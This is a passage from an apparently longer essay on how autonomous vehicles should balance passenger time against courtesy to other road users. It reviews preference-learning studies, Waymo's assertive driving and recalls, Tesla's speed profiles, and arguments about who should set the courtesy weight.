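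The software should stop asking when the best remaining question would provide too little information to justify the person's time. After the two answers in the worked example, that question would provide 0.42 bits. If the designer requires at least 0.3 bits per question, the software continues, and if the designer requires 0.5, it stops. This threshold is one more meta-parameter, but a mistake in it wastes some time or loses some precision and doesn't bias the result towards pushy or timid driving.

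A designer can also combine questions with recordings, as *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) combines them with demonstrations. In the merge, the designer could start with probabilities fitted to recorded traffic instead of equal ones, then use the questions to learn where people want the car to drive differently from the recorded drivers.

### What the questions left out

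Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), reports a user study of the method. Each participant answered ten questions about a simulated car, starting from a shared set of reference weights. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, driving based on their learned weights and driving based on altered versions of them. Participants preferred the learned weights, but most people's learned weights were very similar. The study therefore did not show that the method can capture individual taste, and Sadigh suspects that the simulator and the short list of features were the reason.

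A larger problem is that people's answers can show how close they like to get to other cars, but contain no information about the courtesy weight λ. The objective had five features: staying on the road, staying in the lane, speed, heading and avoiding a collision with another car. In every question, the other car moved the same way in both options and never braked for the person's car, so nobody had to decide how much of another driver's braking was acceptable.

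The same is true of *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018), where the other car also followed a fixed path. Its seven features included distance to other cars, but none measured what the other driver would lose. Its method is still useful for courtesy because it asks people about the features behind a choice as well as the choice itself. This method learned driving preferences faster than comparisons alone did. A follow-up question might show whether a person prefers a wide gap out of consideration for the driver behind or for fear of being hit, which recorded merges could not show.

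To learn λ, the designer has to convey to people how the other driver would react. The designer can simulate the reaction, but then the answers depend on how accurate the simulation is. Another option is to describe the trade in words and look for the point where a person is indifferent between waiting and slowing the other driver. A person who would wait five seconds, but not 15, to avoid slowing someone by 5 km/h has a λ between 1 and 3 seconds per km/h.

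Comparisons can also test weights that came from somewhere else. If the weights score plan A 3 points above plan B but a person prefers B, the weights misjudge the difference for that person by at least 3 points, unless the answer was a mistake. Sadigh used 100 answers to estimate the typical error in a model of a human driver, settled on a bound of 0.1 in that model's units, and then searched for the worst thing the driver could do within that error. The model was accurate enough for a simulated lane change, which stayed free of collisions until the error reached 0.11, but not for crossing a junction, which became unsafe at 0.025.

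### Do people want a car that drives as they do?

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested the assumption behind copying a driver's weights. Fifteen students drove a 15-kilometre course in a simulator. In a second session, they rode as passengers through some of the same situations in four driving styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that the students would not recognise their own driving.

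People tended to prefer a more defensive driving style than their own (p = 0.012), though most believed they were choosing their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they thought was closest to how they drive, but 46% to 67% were wrong about which style that was. One participant, watching a replay of their own lane change, complained that the car "gave a lot of room".

The finding is weaker than the summary suggests. Six of the 15 participants never preferred a style different from their own. When the researchers analyzed the four tasks separately, the difference was significant on only two. The overall test also treated each person's four answers as if they came from different people, which inflated the sample from 15 to about 60. In the first task, where the car had to change lanes around a slowing vehicle and then merge back, participants on average preferred a style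 more aggressive than their own. Several had driven more cautiously than the "defensive" car but liked that car best.

That task matters most for courtesy. Basu and colleagues measured defensiveness with ten features, such as following distance and speed through a junction, nearly all of which concern caution about the road ahead. Only one, the gap to the following car when merging back, measures the room left for a driver behind. That feature was part of the first task, where the "aggressive" car left a larger gap than the "defensive" one. The study therefore supports making a car more cautious than its owner, but provides little evidence about whether passengers want it to be more considerate.

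Researchers at Florida Atlantic University also found a preference for caution when they surveyed a larger group, 352 people, about their own driving. Most would prefer a self-driving car that drives like a less aggressive version of themselves, according to Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021). Since many of Basu's participants could not recognise their own driving when they saw it, these answers may reflect how people see themselves more than how they drive.

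### Learning from a passenger's mood

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, infer a passenger's preferences from emotion scores instead of asking questions. Their system gives each drive a score, which a camera inside the car might one day measure, and assumes that the passenger prefers whichever of two drives scored higher. It then applies the choice formula and Bayes' rule to learn three weights, on speed, smooth acceleration and motion sickness.

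Mo and colleagues used formulas to simulate three passengers. Alice is happier the faster the car goes. Bob trades speed against acceleration and sickness. Zoey likes speed but becomes miserable once her sickness passes a threshold. Each was tested at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness, with 256 simulated drives for learning and four for testing. The average emotion score improved in seven of the nine cases. Some of those gains were fragile, since in two of Alice's three cases only one of the four test drives improved.

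One of the two failures was severe. For the Zoey most prone to sickness, the average score fell from 0.746 to −33.25, because the car drove a little faster and one test drive took her past the threshold for 7.75 seconds. A weighted sum cannot express a threshold. The merge has the same problem. Suppose a person prefers the late merge (6.5 and 1.2) both to the wide gap and to waiting, which no λ can explain. If the three candidates start out equally likely, these two answers change their probabilities only slightly, to 0.25, 0.38 and 0.37, so the method treats a clear preference as noise. Even under the best candidate, this pair of answers had only a 12% chance. That is a warning sign, so a designer should check how well the final weights explain the answers.

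The objective in these experiments had two halves:

C = 0.5 × (passenger's weighted cost) + 0.5 × (collision risk)

Mo and colleagues kept the split at 0.5 each throughout, so that learning would change only the balance among the passenger's own wishes. They therefore set the hardest weight by hand, which is how much the passenger's wishes count against danger to everyone on the road. There is good reason to keep that weight out of a passenger's control, but the passenger still influenced the trade-off indirectly, because the weight on collision risk was fixed while the weights on individual wishes could change. The three learned weights always add up to 1. For the Alice most prone to sickness, the weight on speed rose from 0.33 to 0.97, so speed went from counting a third as much as collision risk to counting about the same. In her test drives, the car came within 1.55 seconds of a collision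 on average at its closest, compared with 3.81 seconds for the equivalent Bob.

A separate *safety supervisor* checked each planned movement over the next 1.5 seconds and replaced it if it led towards a crash or off the road. It stepped in on 1.621% of learning frames, or about one second in every minute of driving, and the full system had no collisions. But neither the supervisor nor the planner's emergency fallback had to stay within the normal limits on movement, and the largest sideways acceleration was 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2. The objective did not measure how a driver in the next lane would react to such a movement.

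### Turning spoken wishes into weights

A passenger can also say what they want. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) describes a system in which a language model receives the passenger's words, a description of the traffic and the current settings. The model returns six whole-number weights from 0 to 10, a target speed and an explanation in everyday language. If the passenger objects to the explanation, the model tries again. The car changes its driving only after the passenger agrees.

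The researchers tried eight requests in a simulated merge. These are the weights for two of them:

| Weight on | "I'm feeling dizzy." | "We are very late, please be quick." |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 9 |
| Acceleration | 7 | 2 |
| Rate of steering | 7 | 3 |
| Steering angle | 6 | 3 |
| Keeping to the lane | 5 | 4 |
| Collision risk | 5 | 5 |

The numbers change in sensible directions. As with Alice, the weight on collision risk looks the same in both columns but has fallen by almost half relative to the weight on speed. The planner also applies a very large penalty, which the model cannot change, to plans with more than a 5% chance of a collision.

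In the merge, the requests made little difference because the surrounding traffic limited how fast the car could go. Its average speed ranged from 3.14 to 3.53 metres per second, and the manoeuvre took between 10.0 and 10.4 seconds. The other traffic had the same speeds in every run, and all the measurements describe the car itself, so the results can't show whether a hurried passenger made anyone else brake. None of the six weights is for courtesy, so a passenger who asked the car to be considerate would get some mixture of caution and smoothness.

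A second test exposed a more serious weakness. The researchers gave the model a written description of a car that had already joined the main road and had a clear path ahead. They used the resulting weights for the whole manoeuvre, including the part before the car had joined, and the car collided with a vehicle that would not give way. Switching between two descriptions at the right moment avoided the crash. The language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might interpret requests better. But here the model had followed its instructions, and the description was false for the first part of the drive. Asking a passenger to approve the explanation would not reliably catch such an error.

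The paper reports no trial with real passengers. Even if such a trial went well, a spoken wish would still be a different kind of evidence from a comparison. "Be quick" shows that a passenger wants speed, but not how much courtesy they would give up for it, so the model has to supply the number itself. A designer who uses a system like this should work out the indifference points of the weights it produces and limit how far any request can move them.

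### Whom to ask

Every study so far in this section asked, or simulated, the person in the car. But a courteous car gives up some of that person's time to benefit someone outside it. The passenger may not see the driver behind them braking, and will rarely know how it felt to that driver.

Asking the other driver instead doesn't solve the problem. In the merge, she would most prefer that the car wait, then that it take the wide gap, and least that it cut in, because she would rank the options by how little they inconvenience her. No finite λ fits these answers best, as with the earlier group of drivers who all waited. A selfish passenger would give the opposite answers, which fit a λ of zero.

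Averaging the two groups is tempting, but the result is meaningless if each person considers only their own side. Suppose half of the answers come from passengers who care only about the car's cost, and half from drivers who care only about their own inconvenience:

| Question | Passengers who choose the wide gap | Other drivers who choose it | Average | λ that fits the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
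| Wide gap or cut in | 12% | 98% | 55% | 0.55 |
| Wide gap or wait | 99% | 12% | 56% | 2.4 |

The two groups nearly cancel out, so each question looks like a tie. The fitted λ is therefore close to the value that would make the question a real tie, which is 0.5 for the first and 2.5 for the second. A researcher who asked only one of these questions would get a precise number that depended entirely on which question they chose.

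Some evidence suggests that people's preferences differ when they are passengers rather than drivers. Basu's participants preferred a different style as passengers from the one they had used as drivers, at least on some tasks, and the researchers cite earlier work in which people wanted lower speeds when someone else was in control. Bansal and colleagues instead questioned drivers outside the automated car, whose ratings of how considerate it was varied with its selfishness factor. Some researchers have begun to include other drivers' interests in the learning itself. Mo and colleagues take their choice formula from a 2026 paper by Wen, Zheng and colleagues on learning from preferences while considering the benefits to following vehicles.

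A designer needs a judgement that considers both people at once. One way to get it is to show each participant the merge from the passenger's seat and from the other driver's, with the other driver's braking visible, and ask how the car should behave without saying which seat will be theirs. The question is realistic because most people who ride in such cars will also meet them on the road. The designer should also ask people who know which seat they have. If passengers accept a two-second wait to spare someone a hard stop and other drivers expect ten seconds, that difference is worth reporting alongside any single λ. Pedestrians and cyclists need separate questions, since they may never ride in the car and a close pass is more dangerous for them.

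## Who should set the weight, and how it is changed on public roads

The companies that build self-driving systems decide how readily their cars give way. Some let the person in the car pick a driving style. Regulators usually step in only when a car breaks a traffic rule or endangers someone. Philosophers and legal scholars have debated whether the rider or the state should make this choice, though they have mostly considered crashes rather than merges.

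### How Waymo made its cars more assertive

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its cars used to be very polite. In a WUKY radio interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, the reporter Katherine Bindley said that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop together, the Waymo always let the other car go first. This could be tiresome for passengers. Bindley's newspaper article *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a frequent rider who avoided taking Waymos downtown and once spent several minutes stuck behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

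By June 2025, the cars had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road, SFist reported. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argued that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what people expect other drivers to do. Chris Ludwick, a senior director, later told Bindley that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco's busy streets, and that cars become disruptive when they are too passive.

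Ludwick's reason has some merit, because a car that waits too long also delays everyone behind it. Suppose that waiting at a junction saves one driver three seconds but delays four drivers queued behind the car by two seconds each. If the courtesy term covers only the first driver, the car waits when λ is high enough. If it covers all five, the car goes at every λ, because waiting delays other people by eight seconds in total and going delays them by three. More assertive driving doesn't prove that Waymo lowered the weight on other people's interests. It may have started to count more of the people affected, or improved its predictions of who would make room. Waymo does not publish its objective, so outsiders can't tell which it did. The company also has a commercial reason to prefer faster trips.

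Riders and other people on the road noticed the new style. The rider who had avoided going downtown told Bindley that the cars now manoeuvred as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes passed other cars uncomfortably closely. A pedestrian was startled when a Waymo accelerated as soon as he had passed in front of it. A driver watched two Waymos zigzag between lanes in a tunnel. At a four-way stop, one set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police officers in San Bruno pulled over a Waymo after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. They couldn't issue a ticket because California law did not yet provide a way to cite a driverless car, though a change was coming.

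These anecdotes don't show how often the cars drove like this. But they do show why the maker's choice is contentious, since the driving that saved the passenger time also frightened the pedestrian.

### Trade-offs and misunderstandings

The clearest evidence of a trade-off inside Waymo's software concerns school buses. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing. In a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, Waymo admitted that some of its cars had stopped for a bus and then driven on while the lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software included features to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. These features caused no such trouble until an August 2025 release changed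 how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car was holding up the bus, and the car moved off to let the bus proceed.

Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. In November 2025 it changed the software so that getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus.

In a sense, the cars were too courteous, because they broke an important safety rule to spare the bus an inconvenience they had wrongly predicted. The case also shows that changing the prediction model, even to improve it, can change how courteously a car drives while the weights stay the same. A hard limit suits this situation better than a weight, because no amount of time saved for the bus justifies passing it while children might be crossing.

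It is unclear whether the change worked. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether Waymo's software update had failed to stop the cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights, and some Waymo cars also stalled at junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff before going. So many cars sent requests at once that some waited a long time for a reply. Lowering λ would not get such a car moving, even though it looks excessively courteous to the people behind, because it is waiting for remote staff to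 respond.

Most of the serious problems in 2026 happened on freeways. In April, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times, and in May seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software to address both causes, and began to resume service on 25 June.

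The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. According to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026), the last three came days after Waymo updated its software to reduce such incidents. On 6 November, a Waymo also tried to overtake police who were weaving across a freeway to slow traffic. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

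California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then suspended its freeway service nationwide. On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was for the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from that problem but was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. The other was for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then something temporarily hid the officer.

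The table sorts these incidents by what the public evidence suggests. One is from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross.

| Incident | Evidence of a trade-off | Evidence of a failure to understand the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling forward behind a pedestrian | Waymo deliberately chose a more assertive style | None |
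| Leaving a stopped school bus | The software put clearing the way above staying put | The car wrongly judged that it was in the way |
| Entering a flooded lane | The car had detected the water and slowed down | It may have misjudged the depth |
| Entering construction zones in the Bay Area | The software may have put other hazards first | The car may not have recognised the zone |
| Entering construction zones in Phoenix | None | The cars did not recognise the closures |
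| Entering closed lanes in October and November | Little | Waymo's filing refers to improper recognition of closed lanes |
| Trying to pass the police | Possibly too much weight on progress | The software probably didn't know what the officers were doing |
| Colliding after an officer disappeared from view | None | The car did not cope with losing sight of the officer |
| Stalling at dead traffic lights | Waymo chose when a car should ask for confirmation | The cars were unsure whether they could go |

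Only the pedestrian case looks much like a courtesy weight, and nobody outside Waymo can confirm even that. The freeway suspension does not prove that Waymo had set its cars to be too selfish. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that the software struggles with novel situations because driving is social behaviour as well as a set of rules. Other drivers who met the police roadblock would have guessed what it was for and stayed behind it, but a car that can't make that guess will behave badly at any value of λ.

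Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). In December 2025, it reported 91% fewer serious-injury crashes. These figures are good evidence that the cars are safe overall, and nothing in them suggests that the assertive style made the cars dangerous. But crash figures don't measure courtesy, because they leave out cases where a Waymo forces its way into a lane and the other driver brakes in time.

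### Letting the rider choose: Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla gives some of the choice to the person in the car. Its driver-assistance system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but requires a driver who watches the road and can take over. The manual page for the system, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five speed profiles:

| Profile | Driving style |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | Stays under the speed limit |
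| Chill | Uses slower lanes and changes lanes as little as possible |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lanes more often still |

The driver can switch profiles by rolling a button on the steering wheel. The car keeps the chosen profile for later trips, so the cautious default lasts only until the driver first changes it.

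Tesla doesn't disclose a courtesy weight for any of these profiles. Its descriptions cover speed and lane changes but not how hard another driver may have to brake. A car in Mad Max could have the same λ as one in Chill and still inconvenience more people because it changes lanes more often. Sloth isn't necessarily the most considerate choice either, since a slow car can hold up a long queue.

Mad Max has attracted the most criticism. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation*, the mode appeared in testing in 2018, and Tesla removed it after a public outcry. In 2019, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that aggressive merging, which he considered the only way to get through traffic in Los Angeles, would carry a slight chance of a minor collision. He said that Tesla drivers would get to choose whether to accept that risk, which leaves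 the driver of the other car without a choice.

Tesla released Mad Max mode to customers in October 2025. Earlier that month, NHTSA had opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the system, covering 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It then asked Tesla for more information about Mad Max and stressed that the human driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. Tesla's manual still listed the mode in May 2026.

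NHTSA's position is clear about who is responsible, but it leaves the driver to make a decision without the necessary information. Tesla could provide that information by publishing indifference points for each profile, such as how much the car will slow the driver behind to save itself five seconds.

### The ethical knob

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, proposed giving passengers a more explicit choice about unavoidable crashes, where the car has to put somebody at risk. Passengers would set a knob that runs from altruist, which favours people outside the car, through impartial, which counts everyone equally, to egoist, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer would only have to make sure that the car carried out the passenger's choice.

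Part of their argument is legal. Many legal systems excuse someone who harms another person in an emergency to save their own life. This excuse applies poorly to a programmer who writes the same decision into a car months earlier, because the programmer is in no danger. It applies better to a passenger, whose own life is at stake.

One objection is that the passenger also sets the knob in advance, with time to think, so choosing "egoist" looks more like a plan than a reaction to an emergency. Another is that people outside the car bear the consequences without having agreed to them. A practical problem is that passengers in a shared taxi may disagree on the setting.

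For courtesy, the knob would set λ. The impartial position corresponds to a λ of 1 on the other person's whole cost, and the egoist end to a λ near 0. The legal argument mostly no longer applies, because nobody needs an emergency defence for making someone ease off the accelerator. The case for letting people choose the setting is stronger in one respect, since human drivers already choose how polite to be and usually only a few seconds are at stake. However, a small imposition matters more when a car makes it thousands of times a year.

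### The case for a mandatory setting

Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argued that letting people choose their own car's ethics setting would make everyone worse off. They too were concerned with crashes. Their argument relies on the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone does worse when all are selfish than when all cooperate.

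The earlier merge has the same structure. Cutting in gives the merging car a cost of 2 and the driver behind a cost of 6, while leaving a wide gap gives them costs of 4 and 2. The table assumes that each rider merges ahead of someone as often as someone merges ahead of them, and adds up one rider's costs over one merge in each role.

| The rider's car | Everyone else's cars | Cost when merging | Cost when another car merges ahead | Total |
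|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | Leave a wide gap | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Leaves a wide gap | Leave a wide gap | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Cuts in | Cut in | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Leaves a wide gap | Cut in | 4 | 6 | 10 |

Each rider saves 2 by cutting in, whatever the others do. If everyone cuts in, each rider's total is 8. A rule that made every car leave a wide gap would reduce that total to 6, so riders could sensibly vote for the rule even though each of them would break it if it were optional.

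But the argument supports a mandatory setting only if the regulator is likely to choose well, which in this example means a λ between 0.5 and 2.5. If the state required a λ of 3, every car would wait, and each rider's total would be 9 for the merge and 0 for the other role, which is worse than having no rule.

The argument also assumes that people take turns in the two roles. A rider who merges in nine out of ten encounters has an average cost of 2.4 per encounter when everyone cuts in and 3.8 when everyone leaves a wide gap, so would vote against the rule. Pedestrians who never ride in such cars would want a higher λ than riders do. A vote can settle the disagreement, but the claim that one setting benefits everybody no longer holds.

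### Would people accept it?

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. Participants approved of other people using cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, but did not want to ride in one themselves. In one survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy different cars, from 0 to 100. The median rating was 19 for a car that would sacrifice them to save more lives and 50 for one that would protect its passengers.

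Survey respondents were also less willing to buy a self-driving car if the setting was mandatory. Their median likelihood of buying one was 59 without government rules requiring it to minimise deaths, and 21 with them. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such rules could therefore lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of a safer technology.

The results may be weak evidence about real purchases, because participants were imagining a certain death that hardly any passenger will face. They are even weaker evidence about courtesy, where the passenger risks arriving a few seconds late. People might well accept a rule about wide gaps even if they would reject one that involved their own death. Taxi passengers also don't buy the car, so the company that runs it matters more than their willingness to pay for one.

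### Altruistic cars at a bottleneck

*When Altruism Meets Autonomy*, published in April 2026, examines what happens when only some cars are considerate. It models a stretch of highway where an entrance and an exit are close together, so vehicles joining and leaving get in each other's way. Drivers in the outer lane who are going straight can stay there or move to the inner lane. Selfish drivers move over too often because they ignore the delay this causes others.

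Suppose that 60 out of 100 such drivers stay in the outer lane when everyone is selfish, and that total delay would be lowest if 70 stayed. If altruistic cars that always stay replace 30 of the drivers, the outer lane becomes slightly slower than the inner one, and selfish drivers move over until only 30 of them remain in the outer lane. The total there is still 60, so the average journey is no faster. The altruistic cars make a difference only when there are more than 60 of them, because by then no selfish drivers are left in the outer lane to move over.

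These round numbers match one of the paper's simulated examples, in which total delay stayed flat until about 60% of the vehicles were altruistic and reached its minimum at about 70%. Partly altruistic cars, which weigh their own delay against everyone's, also reduced total delay, but it levelled off above that minimum. In a more varied mix of drivers and cars, total delay did not start to fall until about 75% of the vehicles were altruistic.

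In this model, a rider has little reason to be the only one choosing altruism, because the choice changes neither the rider's own delay nor the total delay. In the simulated example, once there were enough altruistic cars to reduce the total delay, their own delay rose significantly before it began to fall. The model also suggests that a rule covering a small fleet might achieve nothing at such a bottleneck. But the result depends on selfish drivers adjusting until neither lane is quicker, which may take many repeated trips. The researchers also fitted the model to simulated traffic that was flowing smoothly. The result doesn't apply to an ordinary merge, where leaving a wide gap helps the driver behind immediately, even if few other cars do the same.

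### What experts would allow in everyday driving

The debate about crashes leaves out most of the decisions a car makes. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry, about routine conflicts of interest. One question described a car taking a passenger to an important meeting. The car comes up behind a cyclist going half its speed, on a road where solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane. That lane is empty, but no safe passing zone is in sight. Every minute behind the cyclist makes the passenger half a minute late.

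The researchers sorted the experts' reasons into 13 categories, ranging from moral principles to moment-to-moment control. The experts consistently put safety first and were flexible about the letter of the law. Trade-offs involving efficiency, comfort and public acceptance were more evenly balanced. Suryana and colleagues concluded that a car should be able to depart from a traffic rule when strict compliance would defeat more important values, provided that it can justify the departure and keeps it within limits.

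Waymo has reached a similar view. Ludwick told Bindley that its cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, because drivers also have a duty not to obstruct traffic. This agreement offers some reassurance, but the researchers found their experts through professional contacts and referrals, and did not set out to interview cyclists or other members of the public. The study also identifies which reasons matter but not how much weight to give each, so a designer would still have to decide how long the car should follow the cyclist before overtaking.

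Suryana and colleagues point out that a human driver settles such conflicts case by case, whereas a company has to build its answer into every car. A company that misjudges how closely to overtake cyclists repeats the mistake across its fleet and frightens more of them than a single driver would. This is a good reason for somebody outside the company to review the choice.

### What a regulator could require

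A regulator can set requirements for what the car does. Writing a value of λ into law would not work, because the same value produces different driving in different planners, and some learned planners have no explicit λ.

California already does this for safety. Before Waymo's cars can return to the state's freeways, the DMV wants proof that they reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that also let officials close an area to self-driving cars during an emergency. Cars already inside must leave, and a company whose cars violate the closure may have its permit restricted or suspended. These hard limits leave everyday courtesy to the maker.

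A similar requirement for courtesy could use the speed that the driver behind loses after a merge, as measured in the Waymo recordings described earlier. A regulator could require that the median loss behind a company's cars be no greater than behind human drivers on the same roads, and that the company report hard braking separately, since a few frightening merges would barely change the median. The regulator would also need to measure needless waiting, because a car that never merges would pass the speed-loss test while holding up the drivers behind it.

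Such limits would leave a range of acceptable styles. The maker could choose a default within that range and publish how much it burdens other people, and riders could adjust the style within the same range. The regulator would still have to decide how wide the range should be, and people who walk and cycle near these cars have as much at stake in that decision as the riders.
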